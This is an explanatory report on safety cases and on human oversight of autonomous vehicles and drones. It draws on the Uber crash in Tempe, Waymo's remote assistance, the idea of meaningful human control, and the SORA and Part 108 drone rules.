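Monitors also need tests on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris. The arm's developers wrote 20 requirements and ran monitors alongside its software, and the monitors detected faults that the developers introduced on purpose. In simulation, the arm had appeared to meet the requirements, but the physical tests exposed hardware limitations that the simulation had not shown.

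### Where safety cases go wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

In 2006 a British military reconnaissance plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. Independent review is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewers have the time and expertise to check a case and the will to reject it.

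Waymo has taken several precautions against bias in its safety case. The safety experts who lead the writing did not develop and do not run the methods the case describes, and another internal reviewer checks the result. Each argument has a column for its limitations and another for rejected alternatives. But everyone involved works for Waymo, which profits from a favourable conclusion.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry best practice and the standard ISO 15026-2. This is good evidence that Waymo has a proper process for writing and maintaining its case, but the auditors did not certify that the cars were safe. Some of the British workshop participants who put most trust in independent audits probably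 meant a more thorough inspection. Lee and colleagues propose outside validators who would check that a case is complete and its evidence authentic, and a registry where oversight bodies could compare successive versions.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to confirmation bias is a method called Assurance 2.0. Safety case authors must search for defeaters, then either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They may stop when they can think of no credible new information that would overturn the conclusion.

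The method also allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a vague claim more specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a result, and bringing in evidence. In the crossing example, the four sub-claims come from dividing the top claim, and the figure of 23.4 metres comes from a calculation. For each step, a reviewer can ask what would make it fail.

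Assurance 2.0 also draws on confirmation theory, which measures how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its rivals. If the car missed one person in 10,000 on rainy nights, it would have a 99.6% chance of getting through 40 approaches without a miss. If it missed one in 100, which is far too many, the chance would still be 67%. The clean record is likely in either case, so it is only weak evidence for the lower miss rate.

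A sceptical author can still overlook a hazard. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The failures were in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, automatic software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. The designers had not dealt adequately with that possibility, so more thorough testing against the same requirements would not have helped.

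To make such omissions less likely, Chen and colleagues divide the work into requirements, testing and operation, and examine each stage under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should catch a forgotten maintenance procedure more reliably than a hazard nobody has imagined. For unimagined hazards, Waymo tracks how often its searches find new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate is encouraging only if the searches remain as varied as before.

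Frequent software updates also make a safety case harder to keep valid. A traditional safety case stays valid until the next major design change, which may be years away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a developer who relied on mileage alone would have to start counting again after changing a single line of the planning software. For their target of one death in a billion hours of driving, that would mean another 30 billion miles. In practice, developers reuse earlier evidence and argue that the change does not affect it. Waymo counts data from previous releases if the data remain relevant to how the new release behaves.

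Lee and colleagues favour safety cases that developers update continuously and link to measurements from the road. Suppose Waymo had claimed in its safety case that its June 2026 update would keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and had set a limit of two entries a month. The autumn incidents would have exceeded that limit before California barred the cars from its freeways. The claim would have counted as defeated, and Waymo would have had to restrict the service or justify continuing it.

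Such a limit protects people only if the company sets it in advance and somebody has the authority to act on it. Waymo's monitoring teams can have the service partly or completely suspended, but the company has not published the thresholds for doing so.

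## What human oversight can and cannot do

Human oversight means that a person watches a system and has the power and the opportunity to correct or stop it. Companies and lawmakers use the term for several arrangements, which differ greatly in what the person can prevent. Waymo's staff, for example, can suspend its whole service, but nobody at the company approves a lane change before the car makes it.

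### Four kinds of oversight

| Kind | What the person must know | Time to act | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough about the case to recognise a bad proposal | As long as the action can wait | A single action, before it happens |
| Supervising with power to intervene | What the machine is doing, what is about to happen and where the machine tends to fail | Often a few seconds | An action in progress, by braking, steering or switching off |
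| Assisting remotely on request | The answer to the machine's question | Seconds to minutes, while the machine waits | How the machine interprets a scene or which route it takes |
| Setting policy in advance | How the system behaves across many situations | Days to months | Where, when and how fast a whole fleet drives, and with what software |

According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which draws on Nancy Leveson's work, any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of the process it controls. A person who controls an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

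Human approval suits decisions that can wait. A physician using MYCIN, for example, could think before signing a prescription. A car in traffic revises its plan several times a second, so anyone who had to approve each revision would in effect be driving. Approval also protects people only if the approver checks the decision, and officials often approve a program's recommendations without checking them.

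Policy set in advance, such as California's order keeping Waymo's cars off the freeways, applies whether or not anyone is watching the cars. But officials issued that order only after the cars had entered closed lanes. Remote assistance can deal with a particular scene as it happens, but only if the car detects that it needs help, so it does not help when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

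A supervisor could in principle catch an error that neither the policy nor the car was designed to handle. Supervising is also the hardest of the four jobs, because the supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and then have to act within seconds.

### Why supervision fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used industrial plants and aircraft to explain why people struggle to oversee automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including emergencies. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so, yet they need more skill than usual when something goes wrong. A company that installs a machine because it outperforms the operator also relies on that operator to judge whether the machine is performing well.

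Bainbridge also cited wartime research by Norman Mackworth on loss of vigilance. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked 24 volunteers to track a target and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the missed faults. The results suggest that people stop checking a machine whose reliability is constant when they have other work to do.

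Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not ensure that the driver will intervene in time. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that reliably steered and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. After 30 minutes, that vehicle swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented 21 of 76 drivers from hitting the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

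A driver who has stopped supervising needs time to resume control. Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 review of 129 studies found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, and longer times for people holding a phone or other device. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 180 feet in 2.7 seconds. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who could resume control at their own pace took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The law firm Stewarts has questioned whether the ten seconds envisaged in Britain for a person to take over after a vehicle's request is suitable for every situation.

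Making an automated system more reliable can improve overall safety by less than the gain in reliability, because a supervisor with little to do may catch fewer errors. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and an alert supervisor catches 99% of them. One error gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the car a hundred times more reliable but the supervisor now catches only half of its errors, one gets through every 200,000 miles, so the car and supervisor together are only twice as safe.

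### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person aboard, was in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

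The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's data.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
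|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
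| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not recognize that she was crossing. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

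The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than the software's limits allowed. Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The human supervisor was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, as it began to slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

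The SUV was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Even without the suppression, braking at once would, by a rough calculation, have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour, because the software had a limit on how quickly the braking force could build up. Uber later quadrupled that limit, which would have brought the impact speed down to about 23 miles an hour.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands if both systems sent them. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.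 Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed nine months after the crash.

Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. While the SUV was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without looking up. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before impact. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg.

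Video service records show that the operator's account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had made such a failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one, which let it run more test vehicles. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. Those duties went to a head of operations who had no experience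 in safety management.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

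### Who was prosecuted

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they referred the charging decision to the Yavapai County Attorney (2019). That office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger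 seat while she read a messaging application for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, she was still not watching the road, but her employer's arrangements had contributed to the distraction. She had told NTSB investigators that she was using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction before the crash.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where official and public accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the confusing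 systems they used.

The prosecutions fit Elish's description. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber's managers and engineers had removed the second operator, suppressed the braking and left the camera recordings largely unwatched. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the vehicle. The 18 earlier violations support his view that the problem was wider than one careless employee. Leveson argues more generally that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, and Dobbe applies this lesson to AI.

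The description fits Vasquez's control over the vehicle less well, because she could brake or steer at any time. By the NTSB's figure, she had two to four seconds to respond, so the *Law Journal* article's question of whether a backup driver can reasonably be expected to respond instantly does not apply to her. She had to notice a pedestrian on a lit road, which is an ordinary driver's task. She also broke a rule she knew. She ignored the road for a third of the journey and bears some blame for that, even if the job makes lapses likely.

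Vasquez probably had enough control to deserve some of the blame but not enough to deserve all the punishment. Uber knew that attention lapses and could have designed the job around that. After the crash, it put two people in each vehicle again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. None of these changes required new knowledge about human attention. The NTSB did not treat Vasquez as the sole cause in its report, which shows that investigators can avoid creating a moral crumple zone even when a criminal case creates one.

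### Remote assistance

A driverless robotaxi has no operator in the seat to blame, but its company still employs people who influence what it does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants only answer questions that the cars send and do not watch the cars continuously. A car can reject their advice.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only while cars rarely ask for help at the same time. If each request took 30 seconds, the 70 assistants could handle 140 requests a minute, enough for each car to ask once every 21 minutes. If every car asked once every five minutes, 600 requests a minute would arrive and the queue would grow by 460 a minute. The San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's staff in this way, although the actual request rate is not public.

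Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies that month and published their answers in March. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Without those figures, it is impossible to tell how much of a fleet's good record depends on the staff. The only public hint is old and weak. Markey's letter cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, as of 2021.

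Of the seven companies, only Waymo had remote assistants abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and contact with emergency services. Waymo's overseas staff must hold a local driving licence but do not need an American one.

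The companies also reported latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 (500 at worst) |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 11 feet during a 250-millisecond delay. That delay matters a great deal if someone is steering the car remotely, and Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It matters much less if the car has stopped and is waiting for an answer, because the person takes far longer to read the scene than the signal takes to travel.

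The best-documented error at Waymo was a wrong answer from a remote assistant, with no obvious link to delay or distance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

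All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable when the vehicle can check the advice against its sensors, for instance if an assistant tells it to drive into a wall. But the car in Austin requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus. Vehicles most need advice in situations like this, where they are least able to detect that the advice is wrong. Sending each question to two assistants would help, provided they did not make the same mistake, but it would double the staff time.

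Some companies also let staff move a vehicle remotely. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Markey that American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training. Tesla told him that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla that stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. A remote operator then drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. Two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also involved remote intervention. Low speeds reduce the harm, but the operator must do the supervisor's job with a delay and without feeling the car move.

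Remote staff are most useful after a self-driving car has stopped. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. No assistant could have prevented the collision, because the car had not sent a request for help and nobody was watching.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave a general account of meaningful human control, a phrase that campaigners had introduced in the debate over autonomous weapons. They argued that a system such as a robotaxi can be under this kind of control even if nobody supervises each action or can intervene in time, provided it meets two conditions.

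Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to behave differently if those reasons change. A robotaxi that stops at every crossing because its map contains a stop line does not track the reason for stopping, which is that someone may be crossing. If a person steps out where the map has no line, the car drives on. Uber's SUV failed the condition in much the same way, because its response to a person in the road depended on how the software labelled her, even though she was a reason to slow down under any label.

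Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. A remote assistant who answers one question about one scene hardly qualifies. At Waymo, the members of the Safety Board, which approves new software, are better candidates. At Uber, Vasquez understood that she was responsible for watching the road, and engineers understood the braking rules, but no one had the job of understanding how her role and those rules combined.

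The tracking and tracing conditions also show why adding a human supervisor may not improve control. Supervisors contribute little to tracking if they are inattentive, and little to tracing if they do not know how the machine fails.

Critics ask whose reasons the system should track. A passenger wants to arrive quickly, a cyclist wants more room, and the company wants to keep its cars moving. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accepted in 2020 that these reasons can conflict and that the theory does not determine which should prevail. Somebody has to decide this beforehand, as the British government has partly done in its draft safety principles. The objection is fair, but it applies to any standard for good driving, including the standards for human drivers.

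Tracking is also hard to verify. Engineers can observe only what a car does, so they must test whether it responds correctly as circumstances change, and they cannot test every circumstance in an open environment. In practice, evidence of tracking will look much like the evidence in a safety case. The condition still adds something, because it rules out a car that behaves safely in tests for reasons that would not hold elsewhere.

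The tracing condition may be too easy or too hard to satisfy, depending on how it is read. A company could name one well-informed executive for thousands of cars and claim to have met it. On a stricter reading, nobody meets it, because nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its decisions. A workable standard between the two would require the person to know the system's limits and typical failures well enough to judge whether to release it, and to have the authority to refuse.

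A more basic objection is that a safety board's oversight is not control in the ordinary sense, because its members cannot stop a car that is about to hit someone. Defenders can answer that people often control things through rules and design, as a railway's engineers control where its trains can go. That is a reasonable answer for hazards the designers have anticipated. The board can respond to other hazards only after an incident, so it may have considerable control over the fleet but almost none over any particular crash.

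In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the theory into properties that designers can check. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The assistant in Novi had the authority to send a car past a school bus, but Waymo decided what to ask the assistant, how the assistant saw the scene and how much the car relied on a single answer. If a child had stepped out from behind the bus, blaming only the assistant would have been even less justified than blaming only Vasquez was.

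## Drones flown without a pilot watching

A robotaxi that needs help can stop and wait for a remote assistant, but a drone in the air has only minutes before its battery runs out, and if its motors stop, it falls and could hit people below. Most drones fly within sight of a pilot, who watches for other aircraft and steers away from people. When a drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), onboard equipment, software and remote staff must do this work.

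### What the pilot's eyes did

The first problem is that the pilot can't see **other aircraft** near the drone. Many aircraft broadcast their satellite position by radio (ADS-B Out), and a drone can carry a cheap receiver for these signals. The receiver cannot detect a glider or an old crop-duster without a transmitter, so a drone needs cameras, microphones or radar to find those. A company can also post human observers along the route. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), operators should assume that an observer sees nothing beyond two nautical miles, and a warning should reach the pilot within 15 seconds. A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers two nautical miles in 72 seconds.

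The radio link can also fail, for example when the drone flies behind a building. Designers therefore program a response in advance, such as hovering until the link returns, flying home or landing at once. Each is risky because hovering uses up the battery, flying home takes the drone back over the same streets, and landing at once may put it in a playground.

**Landing among people** is the hardest of these problems in a city. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) applies the European risk assessment method then in use to a drone carrying medical supplies. The operator could not plan a route over empty ground because busy roads and crowded places lay in the way. Hovering and returning to base did not count as protection for people below, because both require a drone that can still fly. None of the method's recognised precautions applied directly.

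One person can supervise many drones well until several need help at once. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 drones, and each needs a decision once every ten flight hours. The supervisor then makes one decision every half hour on average. If a thunderstorm reaches all 20 at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits nine and a half minutes, and its battery may run out first. Each drone therefore needs a safe default action that it can carry out alone.

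### The ground-risk calculation

European operators of riskier drone flights usually assess them with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

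Jiang, Blom and Rattanagraikanakorn (2024), in *Enhancing safety feedback to the design of small, unmanned aircraft*, give the usual formula for expected deaths on the ground per flight hour:

*E* = *λ* × *ρ* × (1 − *s*) × *A* × *p*

Here *λ* is the number of crashes per flight hour, *ρ* is the number of people per square metre below the drone, and *s* is the share of those people sheltered by buildings. *A* is the area in which the falling drone could hit someone, and *p* is the chance that a person in that area dies.

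Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.002 per square metre. If everyone is outdoors and each crash kills anyone within an area of 8 square metres, the expected number of deaths is 0.0001 × 0.002 × 8 = 0.0000016 per flight hour, or 1.6 per million flight hours.

| Situation | Expected deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|
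| Suburb, no parachute | 1.6 |
| Suburb, half the people sheltered indoors | 0.8 |
| Suburb, parachute that prevents nine in ten deaths | 0.16 |
| City centre with 20,000 people per square kilometre, same parachute | 1.6 |
| SORA's target | Fewer than 1 |

The parachute brings the suburban flight well within the target, but over the city centre it only offsets the tenfold increase in people below.

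The 8 square metres are realistic for a drone slightly more than a metre across. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) assigns 6.5 square metres to drones up to 1 metre and 65 to those up to 3 metres. The area is larger than the drone because a gliding drone moves forward as it descends. At an angle of 35 degrees, it travels about 2.6 metres forward between head height and the ground, and it can hit anyone in its path.

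Even a small drone can kill when it falls, although assuming that everyone in the area dies is pessimistic. The camera drone that Jiang and colleagues examine weighs 1.21 kilograms and falls at up to 18 metres per second, so it carries up to about 196 joules of energy. According to one curve they review, based on military data, a 75-joule blow to the head has a 50% chance of causing death. A parachute that slowed the drone to 5 metres per second would cut its energy to about 15 joules. Other injury models give very different results, because there are few real accidents to check them against.

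### From risk to required evidence

SORA turns this arithmetic into a table of ground risk classes from 1 to 10, where a difference of one class means roughly a tenfold difference in risk. The suburban drone falls into class 6. A parachute can lower that by one or two classes, depending on the weaker of two ratings, one for how much protection it gives and one for how good the evidence of that protection is. A well-designed parachute therefore does not lower the class if the operator merely declares that it works.

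Air risk has four classes, from *a* to *d*, based on how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. In class *a*, crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no system for avoiding them. In class *d*, which includes some of the busiest airspace, regulators may require detection equipment that meets recognised aviation standards. A flight below 500 feet over a town usually belongs to class *c*.

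The ground and air risk classes together determine the assurance level, called the SAIL, which runs from I to VI. A parachute lowers the suburban drone's ground class by one, to 5, which with air class *c* gives SAIL IV. Without the parachute, it would be SAIL V. To get below SAIL IV, the operator would have to reduce the air risk as well as the ground risk, because IV is the lowest level possible with air class *c*.

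Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document filed with Estonia's transport authority, gives the failure rate that SORA assumes at each level.

| Assurance level | Assumed limit on losses of control | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|
| I to III | One in 10, 100 and 1,000 flight hours | The authority may accept the designer's declaration |
| IV | One in 10,000 | EASA verifies the design |
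| V and VI | One in 100,000 and one in a million | EASA issues a type certificate, as it does for airliners |

The level also determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. At SAIL IV, the strictest requirements cover the operator's competence and procedures, the outside services it relies on, and the drone's ability to handle bad weather. The radio link, maintenance and crew training must meet a medium standard. The operator must also limit the chance that a runaway drone reaches people outside the planned area, and check the surroundings out to at least 5 kilometres.

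Meeting these objectives makes the assumed failure rate plausible but does not measure it. To show with 95% confidence that a drone loses control less than once in 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 flight hours without any loss of control. A new model has no such record, and later software changes may make part of any record it builds irrelevant.

SORA also sets its target per flight hour, so it does not limit the total risk to a neighbourhood. At 0.16 deaths per million hours, a national fleet flying 10 million hours a year would kill 1.6 people a year on average, and a fleet ten times larger would kill 16. People who live beside a depot would bear much more of this risk than people who rarely have a drone overhead, even if both order the same number of parcels.

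### Crashes in Zurich and Oregon

The calculation assumes that the parachute prevents nine in ten deaths, so it must work in at least nine of ten crashes. In January 2019 a drone making hospital deliveries for Swiss Post came down safely by parachute in Lake Zurich. That May, another of the service's drones crashed in a wood in Zurich, about 50 metres from a group of kindergarten children, but nobody was hurt. Swiss accident investigators found that the parachute had deployed but the line connecting it to the drone had broken. Two deployments are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the May crash shows that a parachute needs its own safety evidence.

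In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB records, which Bloomberg reported in 2025, their laser sensors gave false readings, and the software registered the drones as landed and cut power to the propellers while the drones were still about 200 feet up. A recent software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

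Amazon's previous drone model had switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground, but the MK30 had none. Amazon disputed that their absence caused the crashes. Still, a contact switch would have detected landing independently of the lasers, and the software could have kept the propellers running until both the switch and the lasers indicated that the drone was on the ground.

In October 2025 two more MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and the NTSB opened an investigation. As with Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, drones of the same type can make the same mistake in the same place. Shared mistakes do not change the average number of crashes per hour, but they make a clean record less reassuring, because a fleet may have flown thousands of hours in dry weather before rain exposes a fault that all its drones share.

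### Part 108

In the United States, a certified pilot must normally keep a small drone in sight. Companies that want to fly farther have relied on individual permissions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's association, AUVSI, calls these a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that limited growth. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules, known as Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. They would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including payload, flying at up to 400 feet above the ground, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025).

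The proposal offers companies two kinds of approval. A permit would cover smaller operations and involve a lighter review. A package delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. A certificate would allow larger or riskier operations, but the company would need a formal system for managing safety and would face closer FAA scrutiny.

Under either approval, no flight would need a pilot in the traditional sense. An operations supervisor would be in charge of all the company's flights and answer for their safety. Flight coordinators would watch individual flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, and the company would be responsible for training them. European rules hold the company responsible for safe operation but still require it to name one remote pilot in command of each flight. They do allow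 highly automated flights in which that pilot cannot intervene.

The argument for holding the company responsible is that it makes most of the decisions that determine whether a flight is safe. It chooses the drones, the routes, the maintenance schedule and the number of aircraft each coordinator must watch. A coordinator watching 20 drones has far less control over any of them than Rafaela Vasquez had over Uber's test car in Tempe. Blaming the coordinator for a crash would do little to prevent the next one, but the FAA could get the company to ground its whole fleet until it fixed the fault by threatening to withdraw its permit.

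Critics can reply that a licence protects the public as well as the pilot. Pilots who could lose their certificates have a reason to refuse an unsafe flight, and their qualifications give them some standing against an employer. A coordinator trained only by the company has less reason to refuse and less standing to do so. Responsibility can also become diffuse, as at Uber, where no one had the job of understanding how the braking software and the lone operator worked together.

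The supervisor's post would partly answer this second objection if the supervisor can overrule commercial managers. Otherwise, the company could blame the supervisor instead of a pilot. The case for holding the company responsible is strong, but it does not show that coordinators should be unlicensed. The FAA could hold the company responsible and still require coordinators to pass an independent test.

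### Who gives way

People in crewed aviation objected most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rule, which would give drones under Part 108 priority over crewed aircraft. The exceptions are aircraft that are broadcasting their position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed this rule, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment.

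A pilot cannot give way to a drone without seeing it. FAA guidance has long allowed about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it. At 100 knots, an aeroplane travels about 640 metres in that time, and a drone a metre across is very hard to see from that distance. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing rules, which are based on how easily each kind of aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants BVLOS drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast.

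Other commenters considered requiring aircraft to broadcast their position at low altitude the only workable solution. Detection equipment for drones is expensive, and some doubted that it had proved its value. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to aircraft owners. Cheap portable transmitters could greatly reduce that cost, although a pilot may not notice when one stops working. The FAA also asked for comments on this problem.

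The dispute is partly about who should pay for protection against a danger that drones introduce. Putting a transmitter in every low-flying aircraft may be the cheapest protection overall, but that does not justify making the owner of an old aeroplane buy one for the benefit of delivery companies. The companies could subsidise the transmitters. Giving drones priority before most pilots have transmitters would put the duty to avoid a collision on pilots, who are the least able to see one coming.

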